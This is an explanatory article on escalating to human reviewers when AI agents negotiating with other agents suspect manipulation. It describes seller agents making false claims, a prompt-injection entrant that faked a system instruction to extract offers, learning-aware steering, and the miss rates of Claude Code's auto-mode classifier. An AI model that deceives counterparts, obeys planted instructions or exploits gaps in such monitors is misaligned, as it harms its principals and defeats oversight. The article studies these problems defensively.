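# Escalating to human overseers when an AI agent suspects manipulation by another agent

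## What it means for an agent to escalate under pressure from another agent

An AI agent escalates when it pauses a decision and passes it to a person. The agent is a language model that works in a loop in which it plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use such agents to buy parts, process claims and answer customers. Part of their appeal is the number of deals they can handle. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that an agent can bargain with the many suppliers a firm could never afford to negotiate with one by one, and that a systematic error therefore repeats across all of those deals. The other party now sometimes uses an agent too, which may lie, hide commands in its messages, or spend weeks teaching the first agent a costly habit. People who design these systems disagree about when a person should step in.

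The defending agent is the agent that may be manipulated. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gains or loses from the result. The counterpart is the other agent in the exchange, which acts for someone else. The reviewer is the person who receives an escalated case and decides it, usually a member of the principal's staff.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buyer agents negotiate with seller agents over cars, electronics and real estate, and can accept an offer, reject it and leave, or keep negotiating. Continuing to negotiate only postpones the decision, so a buyer agent that suspects manipulation must eventually accept, decline or escalate. Accepting exposes the principal to a loss if the suspicion is right, while declining gives up a good deal if it is wrong. Escalating takes up a reviewer's time and delays the negotiation, which could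 lose the deal if the supplier's quote is valid for only an hour.

An escalation has parts that can fail separately. The trigger is the condition that makes the agent stop, such as a suspicion score or a price above some figure. The handoff carries the paused decision and its evidence to the reviewer and brings the answer back. The default action determines what happens if nobody answers in time, and a system that defaults to "accept" behaves very differently from one that defaults to "decline". The mandate sets the limits within which the agent may commit its principal without asking. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a company that sends an agent to buy server hardware with authority to spend $20,000, when the manager had meant $10,000. The manager corrects the limit midway, but the agent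 checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit.

Commercial products already work roughly like this. Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers, tells customers that their own staff set the price thresholds and term ranges beforehand, and that a negotiation moves to a human buyer as soon as it needs human judgment. The difficult part is recognizing when a negotiation needs that judgment.

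### Manipulation and hard bargaining

Manipulation is influence through deception, false pressure, planted instructions or steering what the other agent learns. Hard bargaining can cost the principal just as much, but it works through the offer itself, such as a high opening price, a refusal to budge or a credible threat to sell elsewhere. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the discounts that one weak buyer (GPT-3.5, already an old model) got varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was the seller, which the researchers attributed to differences in capability. A poor price is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and an agent that escalated every poor price would mostly be reporting that it had met a better negotiator.

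*Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a recent competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One entrant, "The Art of the Deal," had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. Its aggression was in plain view, so the other agents could decline to deal with it and didn't need a human reviewer.

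Often, though, the difference between hard bargaining and manipulation depends on facts that the defending agent cannot see. A supplier's agent that announces a price rise on Friday is bargaining hard if the price does rise and manipulating if it does not, but the message can be identical in both cases. Some cases remain unclear even when all the facts are known. An entrant in the same competition, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all and then use whatever it learned by listening to get as much value as it could. Whether that is manipulation is debatable, since many human salespeople work the same way.

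### False claims, planted instructions and steering

The most familiar form of manipulation is the false claim, often combined with false urgency. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes seller agents, optimised for profit, that learned to warn that the price would rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and to make false statements about a product's condition or the demand for it. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the tactics included fake certifications and fake popularity, and two buyer models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-2507, paid the manipulating businesses more as a result.

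Sellers do not need training in deceit to behave this way. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave seller agents a one-sentence instruction: get selected more often. Ten real data tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products. Each had a seller agent that could rewrite its 300-character description every round, and the buyer agents saw only the descriptions. On all five models tested, sellers came to claim data fields that their tools failed to return for most products. Buyers' success held up with four of the models. With the fifth, whose sellers also copied each other's wording, the share of questions the buyers got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly what picking at random would give. These were shop listings with no haggling, so only part of the finding carries over to bargaining, namely that competition alone was enough to produce false claims.

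Planted instructions have no close equivalent among human negotiators. A language model receives its operator's instructions and its counterpart's messages as text in the same stream, so a counterpart can write a message that looks like an instruction from the operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the competition that MIT Sloan describes, an entrant called "Inject+Voss" sent the other agent what appeared to be a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one. The message falsely assured the agent that its answers "will not be visible to me". Inject+Voss performed very well, especially at claiming value for itself.

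Steering is slower and requires no false statements. It works on agents that adjust to experience, whether through retraining, a memory of past deals or a bidding algorithm. An agent that steers another is learning-aware, meaning it chooses its moves partly for how they will change the other agent's later behaviour. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) analyses this mathematically for a buyer with a common kind of learning rule, which rarely picks an option whose record so far is clearly worse than the best. The seller lures the buyer into high bids by giving the item away early, then charges very high prices near the end.

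A simplified example shows why the buyer keeps paying. Suppose a part is worth $100 to the buyer, and for 50 rounds a high bid wins it for free. Bidding high has now earned the buyer a total of $5,000. The seller then starts charging $150, so each purchase loses $50, but it takes another 100 rounds for those losses to cancel the earlier gains and make bidding high look no better than staying out. Over the 150 rounds, the buyer has gained nothing and the seller has collected $15,000, the full value of every part. Braverman and colleagues proved that a seller can come arbitrarily close to this outcome even when the part's value to the buyer varies randomly from round to round. They also found a different learning rule against which the seller can do no better than post the same ordinary price every time, so only some learning rules have this weakness. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies the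 same problem for a broad family of standard algorithms.

Language models can do this to each other too, at least in simple games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by defecting in a given round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 each per round. The researchers then trained one player to maximise its return across several of its opponent's learning updates. That player earned 3.96 per round and its opponent earned 0.10. The model was small, the moves were single letters, and the opponent retrained after every 20 rounds, so the result applies most directly to agents that companies retrain on the agents' own interactions.

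### A purchasing agent with 1,000 exchanges a day

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent handles 1,000 exchanges a day with suppliers' agents, of which ten (1%) are manipulative. Suppose also that the manufacturer gains $1,000 from an honest deal and loses $8,000 on a manipulated one.

If the agent accepts everything, the 990 honest exchanges bring in $990,000 and the ten manipulative ones cost $80,000, which leaves $910,000 a day. A detector that flags 90% of manipulative exchanges and 5% of honest ones would catch nine of the ten manipulative exchanges. It would also flag an average of 49.5 honest exchanges a day, because honest exchanges are so much more common. Precision, the share of escalated cases that really are manipulation, is therefore 9 ÷ 58.5, or about 15%. The rest are false alarms, meaning escalations of honest exchanges. At five minutes per alert, reviewing all 58.5 would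 take a person nearly five hours a day.

The detector's precision depends heavily on how common manipulation is. It would be 67% if one exchange in ten were manipulative, and under 2% if one in a thousand were. For half of its flags to be correct when 1% of exchanges are manipulative, the detector would have to flag only about 0.9% of honest exchanges, instead of the current 5%.

If an exchange has probability *p* of being manipulative, accepting it earns the manufacturer an average of 1,000(1 − *p*) − 8,000*p* dollars, or 1,000 − 9,000*p*. This is positive only when *p* is below about 11%. A flagged exchange has about a 15% chance of being manipulative, so declining it is better than accepting it by about $385 on average, though a reviewer who never made mistakes would do better than either.

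| What happens to the 58.5 alerts | Honest deals completed | Manipulated deals completed | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts them all | 990 | 10 | $910,000 |
| The agent declines them all | 940.5 | 1 | $932,500 |
| A reviewer judges every one correctly | 990 | 1 | $982,000 |

The perfect reviewer adds $49,500 a day over automatically refusing every alert. All of that gain comes from approving honest deals that automatic refusal would have rejected, since both approaches stop the same nine manipulators.

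Real reviewers miss some of the harmful cases put before them, and their catch rate is the share of those cases they stop. If a reviewer approves every honest deal, a catch rate of about 31% is enough to match automatic refusal, because at that rate the six or so manipulated deals the reviewer misses cost as much as the rescued honest deals bring in. That threshold is low, but the calculation leaves out the reviewer's wages, the cost of delay, and alert fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up.

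### Where agents already deal with each other

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that companies mostly keep their outward-facing agents on narrow tasks behind strict guardrails. Supplier negotiation is the most developed use. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart within set parameters, although Reid and colleagues report that people still negotiate for the suppliers. MIT Sloan reports that Maersk and Vodafone also use AI negotiators.

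Suppliers on at least one platform have begun to use agents. Holland, in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, gives figures from Keelvar, the sourcing company he runs. Suppliers' agents first bid to buyers' agents there in December 2025, in 74 sourcing events. By July 2026 they were bidding in 1,420, about 8% of all events that month. Growth is fastest in categories like freight and parcel delivery, where a supplier can compute its price from a rate card, which presumably leaves less room for persuasion than open conversation. Agents ran about 15,000 events a month on the whole platform in mid-2026, or about 500 a day. A single manufacturer with 1,000 exchanges a day is therefore probably ahead of present practice, though the comparison is rough because one event can draw several bids.

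Agents have also begun to make purchases. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that it lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, which the merchant and the banks can recognise as made by an agent. Visa and Stripe launched comparable systems over the same period. In customer service, a company can end up in an exchange between agents without having chosen to, because a customer may send their own agent to argue for a refund with a service agent built for human customers. The company may have tested its system only against people.

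Technical standards offer little protection against pressure from another agent. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 to let agents find each other and hand over tasks. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) observes that the protocol covers message transport and the stages of a task but does not address whether a negotiation resists manipulation. For open settings, where no shared rules bind the parties, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterpart may be adversarial, however cooperative it first appears. Their controls against deceptive bargaining include requiring the principal's explicit approval before an agent commits to an irreversible or high-value deal.

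### Who should decide

Human approval is only one way to handle the manufacturer's 58.5 alerts. Its defenders argue that suspected manipulation should go to someone who can check facts outside the conversation and who is accountable for the result. Some would instead send each alert to an automated check first, such as a second model, and involve people only when that check can't settle the matter. Others would limit the agent's authority so tightly that a successful manipulator could do little harm and there would be little to escalate. The choice between these views depends on five questions. Can the agent detect manipulation, given that a false deadline can read exactly like a true one? Can the agent give the reviewer the necessary information when the counterpart wrote much of the evidence? Do reviewers stop the bad deals among all the false alarms, and how many alerts can they handle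 before they no longer do? Does the escalation channel still work under flooding, in which a counterpart deliberately triggers escalations to delay or exhaust the reviewer? And can anything protect the reviewer from the manipulation that reached the agent?

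## The case for putting suspected manipulation before a person

People who want suspected manipulation to go to a person usually argue first that the person has access to facts the other agent didn't supply. Suppose a supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's purchasing agent that the price of a valve will go up by 12% on Friday. The purchasing agent can reread the conversation and compare the claim with past deals, but most of its information comes from the supplier's agent. A human buyer at the manufacturer can phone the supplier's sales manager, or ask a colleague at another plant whether he has heard the same thing.

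This argument is fairly weak on its own, because a company could also give its agent a phone line and a list of contacts. The argument from planted instructions is stronger. Another agent could mistake Inject+Voss's fake system instruction for an order from its own operator, while a human buyer would see a request from a supplier for her lowest price, written in an odd typeface. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to recognise planted instructions and monitors live traffic for attacks, but acknowledges that even together these defences don't guarantee protection. Human review adds a check by someone who doesn't share the model's vulnerability to such instructions, although people can be tricked in other ways.

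A person may also know what the principal wants. Anthropic distinguishes gaps in a plan that an agent can fill by looking something up from those that only the user can settle, because they depend on preference or intent. Only the user can decide, for example, whether to tolerate a bluff from a supplier who rescued the factory during a shortage. The same was true of the spending limit in the server purchase, where a manager had authorised $20,000 but meant $10,000. Reid and colleagues point out that the agent would have avoided the mistake by asking for confirmation just before it closed the deal. Nobody had manipulated that agent, but a counterpart trying to exploit an outdated limit would have faced the same check.

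The last argument is about responsibility. A buyer who approves a bad contract has to explain it to her employer and can lose her job, whereas an AI system, as Reid and colleagues put it, "is not sanctionable and cannot be held answerable for its actions". This matters most when nobody can establish whether Therapist 2.0's rapport-building was manipulation. Someone still has to decide whether to sign, and there is a good case that it should be someone who bears the consequences. Accountability doesn't make the decision correct, though, and it is unfair to hold a reviewer accountable if she can only click "approve". Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back actions it has staged.

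### Who asks for human approval

Reid and colleagues make the most direct request, which is for human approval before irreversible or high-value deals. They advise companies to define in advance which actions are consequential, such as any bid above a certain sum, and accept that pausing for approval will make the system slower and harder to scale. Low-risk, reversible actions can go through automatically, but a person must still review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. "External" would include every deal with a supplier, so a purchasing department would have to narrow it.

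This kind of approval point depends on the size of the deal, so it can help even when the agent doesn't notice the manipulation. But a manipulator can avoid it by keeping each deal just under the threshold.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override their output and stop them, but it does not apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing among other things the late arrival of technical standards. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, the Future of Privacy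 Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

Annex III does not list ordinary commercial purchasing, so Article 14 would probably not cover the manufacturer's agent even then. It would cover an agent that screens job applicants, which may start to deal with applicants' own agents. But the article mostly requires that people be *able* to step in. It requires human confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A company could comply with the rest of the article without ever sending a suspicious negotiation to a person.

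*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should consider but whose orders it need not follow. An AI agent negotiating for somebody else, for example, is a third party, and Claude may treat it with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial. According to the document, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, but pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

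The constitution gives human oversight priority even over ethics in general. This priority requires Claude not to undermine people who legitimately act as a check on AI, such as someone telling it to stop. It does not require Claude to refer hard cases to a person, so an AI purchasing agent could comply fully and never consult anyone about a dubious supplier.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, except where the lack of a firm commitment would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. Bargaining looks like such a case. If an agent decides for itself whether a deal is unusual enough to need approval, a counterpart can try to persuade it that the deal is not. This is much harder if the agent must ask before committing more than $10,000, whatever anyone says.

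OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks text by its source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the application's developer, then those of the user. Quoted text and the output of software tools have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. If the supplier's message reaches the purchasing agent as tool output, the agent should treat "list your three offers" as information about the supplier rather than as an instruction. The specification lists being misled by a third party as one way a model can end up pursuing the wrong goal, and its remedies include asking clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a model should favour reversible actions over irreversible ones, while balancing this against getting the task done.

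This ranking protects some deployments better than others. When a customer sends an agent to argue for a refund, the company's service agent treats messages from the customer's agent as a user's instructions rather than as mere information. The company's own rules still outrank those instructions. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the specification, so these documents are evidence of what the developers intend, not of how the agents behave.

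### Agents that stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence on that from 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The researchers had Claude rate how complex each user's goal was, then compared how often the agent stopped to ask for clarification with how often the user interrupted it.

The agent asked more often than people interrupted, and the gap widened as the work got harder. On the most complex goals, it asked in 16.4% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), while people interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software vendor. The agent also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. At least part of this behaviour comes from training, in which Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing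 instead of assuming.

The agent's reasons for stopping matter more here than how often it stops. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the agent's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include suspicion of another party, which is unsurprising because a coding agent seldom deals with one. The study shows that a model can learn to hand decisions back, and to do so more often when the work is difficult. It did not test whether a model would do so when someone is deceiving it, and a good deception might well make the agent less uncertain. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and the study did not measure whether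 the users' answers improved the results.

The study also found that people with little experience of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that the important thing is whether someone can intervene when it matters. A programmer can intervene because she is watching the agent work. In purchasing, nobody watches 1,000 supplier conversations a day, so the agent has to call a person in.

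Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would cause few interruptions in most of the work Anthropic observed. Of nearly a million actions sampled from agents that other companies had built on its models, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. Purchases are harder to reverse, because accepting an offer usually binds the company.

### When a review is worth its cost

The manufacturer can use its figures to calculate when a review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that an exchange is manipulative, *G* the gain from an honest deal and *L* the loss from a manipulated one. The reviewer stops a share *q* of manipulated deals (the catch rate) and wrongly refuses a share *f* of honest ones. Each review costs *c*, which includes the reviewer's time and the average cost of the delay.

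If the deal is honest, which has probability 1 − *p*, the reviewer approves it with probability 1 − *f* and the manufacturer gains *G*. If it is manipulative, the reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *q* and the manufacturer loses *L*. Refused deals bring in nothing, and the manufacturer pays for the review in every case. On average, escalating is therefore worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*G* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L* − *c*

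Accepting without review is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, and declining is worth zero. The agent should do whichever is worth most.

For the manufacturer's flagged exchanges, *p* is about 0.154, *G* is $1,000 and *L* is $8,000. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of manipulated deals and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones, and each review costs $50. Escalating an exchange then earns about $508 on average, while accepting it loses about $385. Over the day's 58.5 alerts, escalating earns about $29,700 more than automatically refusing them all.

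Escalating beats declining if the catch rate is above about 39%. The earlier threshold was 31% because reviews were treated as free and the reviewer never refused an honest deal. Escalating beats accepting at a catch rate of only about 8%, so a company whose agents currently accept everything would gain from even a poor reviewer.

The best action depends on the level of suspicion. The table assumes the same reviewer, with an 80% catch rate, and varies only the chance of manipulation.

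| Chance of manipulation | Accept | Decline | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $991 | $0 | $897 |
| 4% | $640 | $0 | $798 |
| 15.4% | −$385 | $0 | $508 |
| 50% | −$3,500 | $0 | −$375 |

Escalation is the best choice when the chance of manipulation is between about 1.6% and 35%. Below that range, the reviews and wrongly refused deals cost more than the manipulation that escalation prevents. Exchanges the detector doesn't flag fall below it, since only about one in 940 is manipulative. Above the range, the manipulative deals a reviewer misses cost more than the honest ones she saves, so the agent should refuse the deal without sending it to her.

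Escalating is the best choice over a narrower range of suspicion levels when the reviewer catches less manipulation. At a catch rate of 50%, that range runs from about 2.5% to 18%. At catch rates below about 11%, escalating is never the best choice.

The size of the deal also matters, because a review costs about the same for a small deal as for a large one. If the gain were $50 and the loss $400, the manufacturer would lose about $22 on each flagged exchange by using the same reviewer, so declining would be better. This supports the advice to reserve approval for high-value deals. Whether a deal can be reversed affects *L*. If the manufacturer can cancel within a week, as it could under the clearance periods that Reid and colleagues suggest for shared marketplaces, a manipulated deal costs much less when someone spots it in time, so there is less reason to stop beforehand.

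All of this assumes the agent's estimate of *p* is roughly right. An agent that puts the chance of manipulation at 1% when it is really 15% will accept the deal without asking a person.

### Asking for help in theory

Some theoretical work addresses mistakes that an agent cannot undo. Ordinary learning algorithms rely partly on trial and error, which is unsafe when a single error could be catastrophic. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent sees a situation in each round and either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its goal is to get through every round without a catastrophe. This is demanding because the risk accumulates. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

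The first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern at all, an agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds forever or accept that catastrophe is almost certain. The second is that if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for a standard learning algorithm to pick up, the agent can ask in a smaller and smaller share of rounds and still end up almost as safe as the mentor. It does this by asking when it meets a situation unlike those in which it has already had help.

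Cohen and Hutter reached a related result in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent considers a range of possible models of the world and plans for the worst of them, which makes it reluctant to try anything new. It can defer to a mentor at any step. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, that its chance of deferring approaches zero, and that with high probability it never causes a kind of event that has not happened before.

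These results add to the case for escalation because they suggest, as the cost calculation does not, that the reviewer's workload could fall as the agent learns from her answers. It is doubtful how much this would help against a manipulator, which can word a dangerous offer to resemble the harmless ones the agent has already seen, so that the agent has no reason to ask.

The theory also assumes, optimistically, that the mentor always answers and doesn't get worse at it as the questions pile up. More importantly, both guarantees compare the agent with the mentor. An agent that becomes almost as safe as a careful buyer is worth having. But if the buyer approves manipulated deals, an agent that learns from her will come to approve similar ones without asking, so it can repeat a single mistake of hers many times.

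The main objection to human review is that the reviewer may not be good enough. About 85% of the alerts the manufacturer's reviewer sees are honest, and each manipulative one comes with a story designed to convince her. She must catch about 39% of the manipulated deals for review to beat automatic refusal. If her catch rate fell from 80% to 30%, the $508 gain from each escalation would become a loss of about $108, and the manufacturer would do better to refuse every alert and employ no reviewer. Telling her to be stricter helps only up to a point. If she also refused half of the honest deals, the catch rate she needs would rise to about 70%. Supporters of human review can fairly reply that 39% is not hard to reach for someone with a telephone and a few minutes to use it. But that is a claim about what reviewers do when dozens of alerts are waiting, and it can't be established from the formula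 or the theorems.

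## The case for an automated check first, with people as the last resort

A reviewer with dozens of alerts waiting might do better with fewer. Some people would therefore have a separate model judge most of the suspicious actions and show a person only what it cannot settle. A model reads the thousandth exchange as closely as the first, and it is fast. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an automated approver for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) that took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, compared with about five minutes for the manufacturer's reviewer.

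A separate check also doesn't depend on the defending agent's suspicions. An agent that believes a false deadline has no reason to escalate, but a checking model can examine every purchase, even when the agent noticed nothing wrong.

Anthropic has built such a system for Claude Code, which used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. Users approved nearly all of these requests, and some turned the requests off. Auto mode gives the decision to a second model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it became the starting mode on several plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic justified the change partly with a study in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. Nearly all the evidence about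 auto mode comes from programming, so it applies to bargaining only by analogy. The analogy is closer for planted instructions than for false claims.

### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the checking model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read and search files freely, and may edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later. Users can also permit specific commands in advance, though auto mode suspends any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

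A probe checks material that comes back from outside, such as a web page or the output of a command, for planted instructions. When it flags something, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning telling the agent to distrust the content and go back to what the user asked for. In a purchasing system built the same way, a supplier's messages would pass through this probe.

Riskier actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the checking model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. It mainly checks whether the user authorised this action. A user who says "Clean up my branches", for example, has not authorised deleting a whole batch of them. The classifier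 receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read from outside.

A Claude Code agent can hand part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. The classifier checks the task before the sub-agent starts, because the sub-agent will treat its instructions as the user's own, even if the user never asked for anything like them. It then checks the sub-agent's actions as it works. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews the whole history in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If it finds a problem at that point, it only warns the agent that receives the results. A purchasing agent that assigned one sub-agent to each supplier would rely heavily on this last review, since each sub-agent would read little except its counterpart's messages.

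When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block, and it keeps working. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and users cannot change either threshold. But they can look up a blocked action and approve it themselves.

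These thresholds respond to an agent that keeps pushing, regardless of how serious any single case is, so a counterpart that gets one terrible contract past the classifier won't trigger them. Unattended agents may not reach a person at all. Claude Code originally ended an unattended run that hit a threshold, but Anthropic now has it refuse the action and let the agent continue, unless the operator has set up a way to pass the question to someone. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which works against the habit of asking that Anthropic trained into Claude.

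### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic published error rates in March 2026. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of a company, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

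Suppose the manufacturer ran all 1,000 daily exchanges through a checking model with the first two pairs of error rates. The reviewer is the same as before, with a catch rate of 80%.

| Check | Alerts a day | Share that are manipulative | Daily result if she reviews every alert | Daily result if the agent refuses every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 93 | 10% | $960,900 | $900,600 |
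| Both stages | 12 | 68% | $962,300 | $972,400 |

Most of the deals the fast filter flags are honest, so the reviewer is well worth having at that point. After both stages, about two-thirds of the flagged deals are manipulated. Refusing them all then earns about $10,000 a day more than asking the reviewer, because she would approve one in five of the manipulated ones. She would have to catch more than about 95% of those to be worth consulting. This is a strong argument for making people the last resort, because if the check is precise enough, an imperfect reviewer mostly gives manipulators a second chance.

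The case for an automated check first depends entirely on the error rates, and these rates are for computer commands. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate even for those commands could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse figures. It used 128 tasks written so that the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because agents could do the same damage by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't examine. On the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones, so it was slightly more likely to block a safe action than an unsafe one.

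Ji and colleagues say the result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's figures, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Instructions to purchasing agents are often vague about what they permit. For example, "Get us a good price on valves" does not specify whether the agent may sign a two-year contract to get one.

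### Comparisons with the alternatives

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, where an automated check replaces manual approval.

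The difference is large, but it may not all be due to auto mode. The data come from before auto mode became the default, so the people who used it may have had different habits or different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. And Anthropic was assessing its own product, with a model as the judge.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test how well AI agents resist planted instructions. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex programming agent with its own automatic reviewer.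 OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Auto mode contributed little to the zero result. Without permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so the classifier had almost none to stop. The rival system is better evidence that a second check helps. Without its automatic reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of the successful attacks.

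Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The test included attacks that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement did not come only from memorising Apollo's examples.

### Bad bargains look authorised

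Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, planted instructions hijack it, or it pursues its own goal. Anthropic tuned the classifier for the first two. Being deceived into a bad deal is a different kind of failure, because the agent does what its principal asked, but on terms it would have refused had it known the truth.

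Suppose the manufacturer's agent agrees to pay 12% more for valves because it believes the price will rise on Friday. A classifier that checks whether the principal authorised the action would probably allow the purchase, because the principal did tell the agent to buy valves. Auto mode's default rules cover code, data and computer infrastructure, not prices or contract terms. The classifier also doesn't receive the supplier's message, so it couldn't detect that the deadline was suspicious even if it had a rule about deadlines.

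A company could write its own rules for the classifier in plain English. The most useful rules would probably limit what the agent reveals. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a class of rules that block an action whatever the user has said, and a buyer could use one to stop its agent from revealing the highest price it would pay. That would defend directly against Inject+Voss, which got other agents to list their offers, but not against the false deadline.

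### Whether the checker makes the same mistakes

An automated checker helps little if it misses the same manipulation the agent misses. The manufacturer's agent fails to notice one manipulative exchange in ten, or about one a day. A checker that misses 17% of manipulation, independently of the agent, would let one of these through about every six days. If it missed 80% of the cases that fool the agent, nearly six a week would get through, even if its overall miss rate looked acceptable. A company therefore needs to know how often the checker accepts the agent's errors, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring that overlap directly.

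*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Mixing different models reduced the problem, but some cases were hard for all of them. Buying the checker from another company therefore helps but doesn't guarantee independent failures, a point that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also makes.

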